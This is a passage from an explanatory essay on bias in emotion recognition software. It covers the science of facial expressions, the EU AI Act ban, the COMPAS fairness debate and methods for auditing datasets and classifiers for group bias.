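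The largest study on this side, *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021) by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. One network rated the expressions, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. About 70% of the pattern of links between expressions and contexts was the same across twelve regions of the world. This is good evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary local customs. However, the expression network had learned its sixteen categories from the judgements of English speakers in India, and the study measured what was happening in the videos, not what people felt. With so many videos, even slight tendencies are detectable. If a certain smile appeared in 22% of wedding videos and 20% of all others, researchers could be sure of the difference,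 but the smile would barely help them guess whether a particular video showed a wedding.

The two sides disagree less than popular accounts suggest. Keltner himself has written that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions, and Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Researchers still dispute whether the variation is part of emotion itself or comes from display rules. This hardly matters for software, because a camera records the face after display rules have had their effect. If a worker hides anger behind a smile, the camera records a smile whichever theory is right.

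### How a weak link becomes a difference between groups

A weak link between face and feeling leads to group bias when its strength differs between groups, or when people use stereotypes to make up for what the face doesn't show. The weakness alone does not necessarily favour one group over another, because a program that guessed at random would be equally bad for everybody.

Display rules can produce the first problem. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 people who are happy and 100 who are not, but group B has a stricter norm against smiling at strangers.

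| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and smiling | 60 | 30 |
| Happy but not smiling | 40 | 70 |
| Not happy but smiling | 20 | 10 |
| Not happy and not smiling | 80 | 90 |

If a program detects every smile and labels each smiling person happy, 75% of those labels are correct in each group. But the program misses 40% of the happy people in group A and 70% of those in group B.

Suppose the developer obtains a million more photographs from group B, learns what everyone in them really felt, and tells the network which group each person belongs to. If the smile is the only relevant information in the photographs, the network's answers will stay the same. Unhappy people outnumber happy ones among the unsmiling in both groups, so "not happy" is still the most accurate answer for anyone who isn't smiling. The developer could reduce the share of happy people missed in group B to 40% by having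 the program call a random 43% of the group's unsmiling members happy. The program would then wrongly call 49% of the unhappy people in group B happy, compared with 20% in group A.

Some movements also have local meanings. Barrett and colleagues give the example of quickly raising the eyebrows, which combines two action units that appear in the supposed expressions of surprise and fear. Samoans do this to say yes, while in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other. A program that treated raised eyebrows as surprise would therefore make many more mistakes about Samoans than about Japanese people. More examples from Samoa could help if the system also received information about the context, such as whether someone had just asked the person a question.

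Stereotypes enter the training data through annotators, who have to label photographs from the web even when a face is ambiguous, and can rely on the setting, the clothes or beliefs about the person's group. Those beliefs have more influence when the link between expression and emotion is weak. Suppose that people scowl in 25% of angry moments and 10% of others, and that an annotator assumes that 20% of the people in group A and 40% of those in group B are angry. By Bayes' rule, an annotator who sees a scowl should put the probability of anger at 38% for a member of group A and 63% for a member of group B, and so label only the second face "angry". If people scowled in just 1% of the other moments, the probabilities would be 86% and 94%, and both faces would get the same label. Annotators don't calculate like this, but the experiments on race and anger described earlier also suggest that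 stereotypes matter most when expressions are unclear.

The claim that no data could make emotion recognition fair is therefore not true in general, but it holds when the photographs lack the information needed to tell happy people from unhappy people in one of the groups. When the photographs contain that information but the labels or the sample are poor, the usual remedies can still help.

### Labelling the smile and not the feeling

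Many developers defend their software by saying that it identifies only expressions, not feelings. This avoids most of the objections, because two trained coders can check whether a person's lip corners are raised without judging whether the person is happy. The software can still be biased. OpenFace, for example, detected lowered brows less accurately in men than in women. But researchers can measure that error by comparing the software's output with expert coding.

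Most facial expression recognition does not fit this description, however, because its labels are emotions that annotators judged faces to show, not coded movements. The annotators did not use a fixed definition of an "angry" face, even though the developer may say that "angry" is just the name of a type of face.

Companies' marketing of the software also undermines the defence. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's description of its Emotion API, a service that other companies could build into their products. It returned scores for eight categories, including contempt and "neutral", and Microsoft told customers that these emotions were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions." A customer who read that would reasonably take a high anger score to mean that the person was angry.

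The narrower claim is enough for a few uses. A broadcaster that wants its newsreaders to smile cares about the smile itself. But a shop that films its customers, or a company that tests advertisements, wants to know whether people like what they see, and a count of smiles helps only if smiles indicate liking. If the software leaves that inference to the buyer, the buyer is unlikely to know how often it is wrong or for whom.

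### Companies withdraw their products

HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, used to include facial movements in its automated assessments of job candidates. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. It said the visual data added little to what it could predict from their words, which it continued to analyse. This reason is as much commercial as scientific, but it fits the view that faces carry little of the information an employer wants.

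Microsoft gave reasons closer to those of Barrett and colleagues. In June 2022 it closed its emotion inference service to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's work on responsible AI, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. Microsoft also withdrew its tools for estimating gender and age and for detecting smiles, so it didn't rely on the narrower claim. It made an exception for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

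These decisions removed two products, but developers can still build tools that classify emotion. They no longer need a specialised service, because general-purpose models will name an emotion when given a photograph, as the study of visible teeth showed.

### The European ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's stated reasons closely follow the review by Barrett and colleagues. Recital 44 lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings of emotion recognition, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The recital adds that the technology can lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights.

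The Commission published its guidelines in the same month to explain where the ban applies. They are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator. The guidelines separate expressions from feelings, as developers do. Software counts as emotion recognition if it infers from a smile that a person is happy, but not if it only detects the smile. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a tired driver. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or the way someone types, not from written text.

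The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include job candidates as well as employees. A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their webcams and voices. It may use such a system to train them if it keeps the results from the personnel department and the results do not affect their jobs. It may also track its customers' anger. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, lists emotion detection in an online language course as another permitted use.

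If software can't tell whether an employee is angry, it presumably can't tell whether a customer is either. According to the guidelines, the ban covers only work and education because workers and students have less power there and are poorly placed to object. That is a good reason to protect them first, but it means that the limits of the ban don't match the scientific objection. The medical and safety exception fits that objection even less well, because a wrong reading may do more damage in a hospital than in a shop. The guidelines justify the exception by the benefits that emotion recognition can have for care and safety.

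Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover counts as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the ban in force and did not delay the separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them.

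| Rule on emotion recognition | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to inform the people analysed | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for permitted systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The postponed duties include looking for biases in the data and correcting them. The 2026 regulation allows AI developers and companies that use AI systems to process sensitive personal data for this purpose under strict conditions, which makes it easier to obtain the group labels that audits need. But the Act does not require the makers of permitted emotion recognition systems to make these checks until December 2027. Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply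 by August 2030.

California has considered a similar restriction for workplaces. *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a bill, AB 1883, that would prohibit employers from using AI to read or infer workers' emotional states. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reported in October that the planned ban also covered the collection of neural data.

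## The view that an accurate group difference is not a bias

The explanations so far attribute differences between groups to a fault, but some researchers object that there may be no fault. If a larger share of the men than of the women in a set of photographs are angry, a system that labels more of the men angry has described the photographs correctly, and a developer who forces the two shares to match has to mislabel somebody. On this view, a fair system gives two people the same answer when the evidence about them is the same, even if the group totals differ. Defenders of this view developed the argument in a dispute about American courts.

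### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, gives each one a risk score from 1 to 10. It uses a questionnaire that covers topics including earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. The news organisation ProPublica studied arrests made during 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. It obtained the scores of over 7,000 of the people arrested and looked up which of them faced new charges within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) accused the software of bias against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

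Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its risk labels were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), supports this. Of the defendants predicted to reoffend, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants did. The scores were also calibrated by race, which means that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that, among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

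### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had their sums right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and $p$ is the group's base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the system misses.

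The equation can be derived by counting the people flagged in a group of 1,000. The system correctly flags $1{,}000\,p\,(1-\text{FNR})$ people, and for each of them it wrongly flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ others. The false positive rate is the total number wrongly flagged divided by the $1{,}000\,(1-p)$ people who lack the property. The table shows the results for two groups, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

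| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 300 |
| of these, found | 400 | 240 |
| People without the property | 500 | 700 |
| of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The system's positive predictions are equally likely to be right in both groups, and it misses the same share of the people it should flag in each. Yet an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent person in the second. To cut the first group's false positive rate to 8.6% without changing its positive predictive value (PPV), the developer would have to let the system miss 66% of the people it should flag in that group. If the developer instead set both error rates at 20% for both groups, a positive prediction would be right 80% of the time in the first group but only 63% in the second.

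In Chouldechova's data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have had the same values for both groups on all three measures.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1 that stand for probabilities. Let $y$ be the average score of people who have the property and $x$ the average score of those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, which rearranges to

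$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ must be the same in both groups but the base rates differ, then $p/(1-p)$ differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if $y$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, which means the system predicts perfectly. If the base rates are equal, a system can meet all the conditions without predicting perfectly. For example, a developer could give everybody the base rate as a score, though such a score would be useless. A system can come close to meeting all the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human judges.

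The theorem does not determine which measure a court should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend none. It also does not show that the gap ProPublica found had to be as large as it was. With a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% for both groups, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were further apart because COMPAS missed a far smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The theorem also takes the base rates as given, whether or not they are correct.

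Developers can partly avoid the conflict by keeping the scores calibrated and equalising error rates only in the decisions, as in work described in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). This usually requires a different cutoff for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ties the choice of fairness measure to how the system is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a medical test that leads to a further check, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive jails someone who would not have offended. A doctor who compares every patient's score with one cutoff needs calibrated scores.

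### The case for one cutoff

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cutoff to everyone. The cutoff depends on how society weighs the harms of each decision. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, a court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 25%. The false positive rate is a poor check on this rule because it also depends on how many people in each group are far above or below the cutoff, so two groups held to the same cutoff can have very different false positive rates.

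In Broward County, the least harmful way to equalise those rates would be to jail Black defendants with a risk above 31% and white defendants with a risk above 17%. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two figures, but the argument only works in this order.) Courts would then jail a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this hurts both groups. Courts would jail white defendants needlessly, and since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, Black communities would suffer most of the crimes committed by released high-risk Black defendants.

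In the earlier study, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that if courts detained the riskiest 30% of defendants under a single cutoff, they would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Equalising the two groups' false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people in jail would be there only because of that constraint. These estimates leave out any long-term effects of detention on defendants and their communities.

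A system may even need to use group membership to be accurate. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, but COMPAS scores did not account for this. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who relied on the scores without adjusting them would have been too harsh on women. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

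*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, which typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that ignored race put a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. Such a model would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened, even though all of them could expect to benefit. The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), most people got the same recommendation with or without race in the model, and being tested made little difference to the rest. Medicine is now moving away from using race, according to Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), in which a doctor welcomes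 new guidelines for predicting heart disease.

The philosopher Brian Hedden tries to show that fairness does not require equal error rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who are each given a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, twelve coins have a 75% chance of heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the expected false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the expected false negative rates are 10% and 40%. These rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, and nobody has suffered an injustice because of their room.

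Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and his example rules out all of them except calibration. He concedes that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects how people live. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today.

Calibration is also easy to abuse, as defenders of accuracy point out. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups 20% reoffend, and defendants are jailed if their estimated risk is above 30%. The official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet only Black defendants go to jail. A developer can cause the same harm by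 accident, by leaving out information that matters for one group. Calibration also doesn't show that a developer took special care. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that ordinary training often produces it.

### Three replies

The argument from accuracy requires correct records of the outcome being predicted, and the records for COMPAS came from the police. Suppose that 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 32% and 20%, and anyone relying on a score calibrated to those records would mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so such an error could be large. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest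 records can be biased and recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less prone to this problem. The gap remained on that measure, as 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that past discrimination helped to produce real differences in reoffending, but they think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for reflecting those differences accurately.

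Another reply is that a group average is weak evidence about an individual. In Chouldechova's data, about 46% of Black and white defendants together reoffended, compared with 51% of Black defendants. Learning only that a defendant is Black therefore raises the estimated chance of reoffending by about five percentage points. That increase counts against every Black defendant, though nearly half will not reoffend. Defenders answer that every prediction about a person relies on what similar people did, whether they are similar in race, age or criminal record. That is true, but better evidence about the person can make the group irrelevant. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model from the other information in the file, adding race did not improve its predictions.

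The last reply is that even an accurate pattern should not be the basis for a decision. Hedden mentions the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who in 1995 was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Even if most of the Black men in the building had been staff, she would still have wronged him. The legal scholar Ben Eidelson, in an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), adds that some objections grow stronger as predictions improve. If people have had unequal chances to acquire what an employer counts as merit, a system that measures merit perfectly will pass on all of that inequality.

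How a score is used also matters. Chouldechova calculates what happens if judges give high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average gap between the groups is the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With COMPAS's error rates and a twelve-month difference between the sentences, Black defendants in this group would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants, even if the scores were calibrated. But if a high score brought help with housing or treatment instead of a longer sentence, the same difference in error rates would benefit Black defendants.

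### When gender is evidence of anger

If men really do frown more than women in photographs, whether a man's gender is evidence of anger depends on why men frown. They may be no angrier than women and simply look stern when they concentrate or pose. Suppose that 10% of each gender is angry, and that frowns appear on half of the angry people, 20% of the men who aren't angry and 10% of the women who aren't. A frown would then indicate anger 22% of the time on a man and 36% of the time on a woman, so an accurate model would treat a man's frown as weaker evidence of anger than a woman's.

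If the men in the photographs are angry more often, being male can count as evidence of anger. As in the earlier examples with race, this matters most when the expression is unclear. Suppose that 20% of the men and 10% of the women are angry, and that an ambiguous expression is 6 times as common among angry people as among others. A man with that expression is angry 60% of the time and a woman 40% of the time, so the model labels only the man angry. If a clear expression is 100 times as common among angry people, the figures are 96% and 92%, and the model would label both people angry even without gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel's test is whether a trait adds predictive power, so by that test a developer can drop gender for clear expressions with almost no loss of accuracy, and has a case for using it only when the expression is hard to read.

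Even that case requires a trustworthy measure of anger. Rearrest is a flawed measure of reoffending, but it is an event separate from the score. AffectNet has only annotators' impressions of the faces, and these may already contain the stereotype. Chen and Joo found that annotators labelled men with lowered brows angry more than twice as often as women. A model could be perfectly calibrated to such labels and still be wrong about men. The base rate would also have to come from the place where the system is used, since men in web photographs may be angrier or calmer than men at a shop counter.

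If those conditions held, using gender could improve an estimate of how many faces in a large archive are angry, and no individual would suffer from the mistakes. Using gender is much harder to justify when a guard is deciding whether to stop a particular man, because the extra false alarms would fall on calm men with ambiguous faces. Emotion recognition software can also report that an expression is unclear, whereas a bail judge has to either detain or release the defendant.

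## Can bias be seen in the data, or only in what a system does?

An auditor can look for bias in the training data before a system is trained, or compare the finished system's answers for different people. Checking the data first gives developers a chance to correct it before training. But training can weaken or strengthen a link between group and label, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone how the system will behave. Auditors of commercial products often have to test the system because the company has not disclosed its training data.

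### What people notice in training images

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people without technical training can spot bias by looking at the images a system learned from. They ran three online experiments with 769 participants and 12 versions of a prototype that recognises facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the images used in each experiment. In the first, the training images paired happiness with white faces and sadness with Black faces. In the second, some participants saw only white faces for both emotions. The third added the reverse pairing, an all-Black set and a set with no link between race and emotion. It had equal numbers of Black and white participants.

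The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias, even when all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. They mostly began to suspect bias when they saw the system misclassify Black faces while classifying white ones correctly. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

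Sundar concludes that people failed to see the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Given the question asked, participants may instead have noticed that the happy faces were white without realising that a system would learn from this. In either case, showing people the training images did little to warn them. Judging a system by its visible errors is also risky, because it can look fair on a few clear smiles and still fail on ambiguous faces.

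### Measuring a link in a dataset

A program can measure imbalances in a dataset that people overlook. In *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) compared measures of group shares and of the link between group and label on 20 facial expression datasets, and found many of the measures redundant. Some of the simpler measures also lose information. For example, the share of the largest group is 50% both in a dataset with two equal groups and in one with a group of 50% and five groups of 10% each. The effective number of groups, introduced earlier, is 2 for the first dataset and about 4.5 for the second.

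Cramér's V is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which emotions are skewed or in whose direction. Ducher's Z gives a separate figure for each combination of group and label. When a combination is more common than chance would predict, the formula is

$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g, p_y) - p_g\,p_y}$$

Here $p_g$ is the group's share of the dataset, $p_y$ is the label's share, and $p_{gy}$ is the share of examples with both. The numerator is how far $p_{gy}$ exceeds the share expected if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. When a combination is rarer than expected, a matching formula divides the shortfall by the largest possible shortfall and gives a negative result.

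Suppose a dataset has 60 men's faces and 40 women's, and ten of the faces are angry, nine of them men's. If anger were unrelated to gender, six of the ten would be men's, so there are three more than expected. The largest possible excess is four, if all ten were men's. Z is 3/4 = 0.75 for men and anger, and −0.75 for women and anger. The result is fragile with counts this small. If eight of the angry faces had been men's instead of nine, Z for men would have been 0.5.

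The measure does not explain the link, because Z would be 0.75 whether the men scowled more often or the annotators read more anger into their faces. Chen and Joo therefore compared the labels with action units.

### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of billions of web images with their captions, which developers have used to train image generators. It does not record who is in the pictures. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, drew about a million links from it, managed to download 464,161 images, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, assigned an emotion.

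FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. Both classified 50% to 60% as white. Men were over-represented among the angry faces, with a Z of 0.42, and women among the happy ones, with a Z of 0.19. If men make up about 60% of all the faces, a Z of 0.42 means they make up about 77% of the angry ones.

Links between race and emotion were weak and depended on whether FairFace or DeepFace had estimated race. The two programs' estimates differed even on the demographic makeup of the data. FairFace classified more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did, and Black women were slightly over-represented according to FairFace but under-represented according to DeepFace.

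The findings about emotion are partly circular, because a classifier supplied the emotion labels. The classifier, Emo-AffectNet, learned from existing emotion datasets and matches AffectNet's labels on 66.4% of AffectNet's test images. If it had learned to associate anger with men's faces, it would label too many men as angry in any dataset. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 men and 50 of 1,000 women in a dataset are angry, and that a classifier detects 80% of the angry faces of both genders. If it also wrongly labels 6% of the other men and 2% of the other women as angry, it will count 97 angry men and 59 angry women. Z would then be 0.24, even though gender and anger are unrelated in the dataset.

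Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report a narrow error range for the link between men and anger, from 0.40 to 0.43, but this range accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Using two programs to identify gender does not rule out errors in the emotion labels, because both analyses rely on the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that separating bias in the dataset from bias in their tools will require human labels or people's self-descriptions. The result is plausible, since AffectNet's human labels show the same pattern, but the size of the link in LAION-5B remains uncertain.

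### How well the data predict the model

A link in the data matters more if it predicts what a model will do. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a smaller relative of LAION-5B. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in its images. They then took about 2,300 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". Among the images that had each word in the caption and showed only men or only women, they calculated the share that showed women. Finally, they measured how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images with text, linked the same word with pictures of women or men.

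The skew in the data predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias from word to word, depending on the test pictures, and about 64% for the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that data matter and that auditing them can be useful. These percentages measure how well the skew predicts differences in bias between words, not how much of the bias comes from the data. A model that doubled every skew in its data would score 100%, because its bias would still be proportional to the skew. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captions with these words belonged to pictures of people who were not white.

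### Comparing people with the same smile

An auditor can test a finished system by comparing its answers for people who are alike in the relevant respects but belong to different groups. Early tests of emotion recognition made simpler comparisons. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017) describes a contest in which accuracy hardly differed between age groups or between men and women. Howard, Zhang and Horvitz warned in a pilot study, *Addressing Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms*, that the training data of online emotion services may not represent their users. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) appears to be the first audit of such services for racial bias.

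Lauren Rhue ran 400 official portraits of professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season through services from Face++ and Microsoft. She explains in The Conversation that she used these portraits because the players were similar in age, gender, athleticism and clothing, and all looked at the camera. On average, Face++ rated the Black players twice as angry as the white players, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

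The Black players might have smiled less, so Rhue also compared players with similar smiles. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100 and Gordon Hayward, who is white, a score of 48.1. Yet it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Across the whole set, Face++ rated Black players angrier than white players however broadly they smiled. Microsoft's service rated Black players more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as the smiles widened. A system that uses race as weak evidence of emotion would behave like Microsoft's, because a clear smile would outweigh race.

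This method works without knowing what the players felt, because it only tests whether a system gives the same emotion scores to players with the same smile. But the match depends on the accuracy of the smile score, which in Rhue's example came from Face++ itself. If Face++ underrated Black players' smiles, the Black players in each pair were really smiling more broadly, and the true gap in anger was larger than Rhue measured. If it overrated them, the true gap was smaller. Two players with equal smiles can also differ in their brows, beards or lighting.

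### Smiling faces that a system called negative

Khan and Stinson examined both data and systems. In their samples from AffectNet and RAF-DB, they looked for posed expressions and recorded skin tone. Only 4% of the 761 images showed people with the darkest skin tones. That is about 30 faces, or roughly four for each emotion, which was too few to check whether annotators had labelled dark-skinned people differently. An audit of data can show that a group is nearly absent, but it can then reveal little about how annotators labelled that group.

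They tested two classifiers, one trained on each dataset. They aimed to examine 50 faces for each combination of perceived race and predicted emotion, and examined 2,650 in total. The first two columns of figures below give the shares of smiling and neutral faces among those the classifiers called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and the last column gives the remaining share.

| Perceived race | Smiling | Neutral | Other expression |
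|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

The share of smiling faces differed statistically significantly from that of white faces for every group in the table except Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The share of neutral faces differed significantly for every group, including Middle Eastern faces, at 51.4%. When the classifiers gave a white face a negative label, the face showed something other than a smile or a neutral expression in 44% of cases, compared with only 16% for Black faces.

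Khan and Stinson describe these differences as higher error rates, but the shares are not false positive rates. Two groups can have very different shares even if the classifier mislabels their smiles at the same rate. Suppose each group has 600 smiling people and the classifier calls 5% of them, or 30, negative. If it also gives a negative label to 100 unsmiling people in the first group and 50 in the second, smiles make up 23% of the negative answers in the first group and 37.5% in the second. These are almost the same as the actual shares for white and Southeast Asian faces. The quotas distort the shares further, because a rare prediction such as disgust counts as much as a common one.

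Even so, the figures show that a negative answer was less reliable for most of the other groups than for white people.

### Changing one feature of a face

No two people differ only in race or gender, but an edited photograph can come close. In a counterfactual test, an auditor changes the apparent group of the person in a picture, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the system's answer changes. Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, state the condition for a fair classifier $Y$ as

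$$P(Y_{A \leftarrow a}(x) = y \mid x) = P(Y_{A \leftarrow a'}(x) = y \mid x)$$

where $A \leftarrow a$ means that the editor has set attribute $A$, such as gender, to the value $a$ in image $x$.

In their editor, an encoder network compressed each face into a list of numbers, and a decoder network rebuilt the face from it. During training, another network predicted the person's gender from the list, and the encoder learned to leave out the information that made this possible. The decoder received gender as a separate number, so changing that number changed the apparent gender and little else. Joo and Kärkkäinen also held smiling and age fixed, and kept only the changes to facial skin so that hair and background stayed the same.

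Researchers made seven versions of each face, from very masculine to very feminine, and ran them through image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. The slope of the answers across the seven versions shows how much a label depends on gender. More feminine versions received labels such as "nurse" more often. Changes in race affected the labels less than changes in gender did.

Newer image editors follow written instructions. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructs its editor to change only the face and to preserve its expression and approximate age. An audit of emotion recognition needs the expression preserved, because a classifier should change its answer if the edit alters the smile. But *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) reports that the models it tested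 made more unintended changes to pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men. An auditor could mistake the effects of such changes for racial bias in the classifier.

Even a perfect edit leaves out part of the difference between groups. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent sex of people in photographs and had human annotators discard the poor edits. A classifier trained to detect blond hair changed its answer for 10.3% of the edited faces. Training a classifier to give the same answer for the original and edited pictures reduced this to 2.5%, but the gap between its answers for men and women with the same hair colour grew from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

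The researchers explain that such a classifier can rely on features like hair length. The edit changes beards and jaws but not hair length, so a classifier that treats long-haired people differently can pass the test. It will still give men and women different answers, because more women have long hair. Comparing groups reveals this difference, while the edit shows that facial features are not the direct cause.

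A smile classifier in the same study changed its answer for 18.1% of the edited faces. Training reduced this to 9.2%, but the gap between men and women rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points. Some of the changed answers may have been correct, since a second set of annotators found that the edits had not always preserved features such as the smile.

### An audit of hiring tools in use

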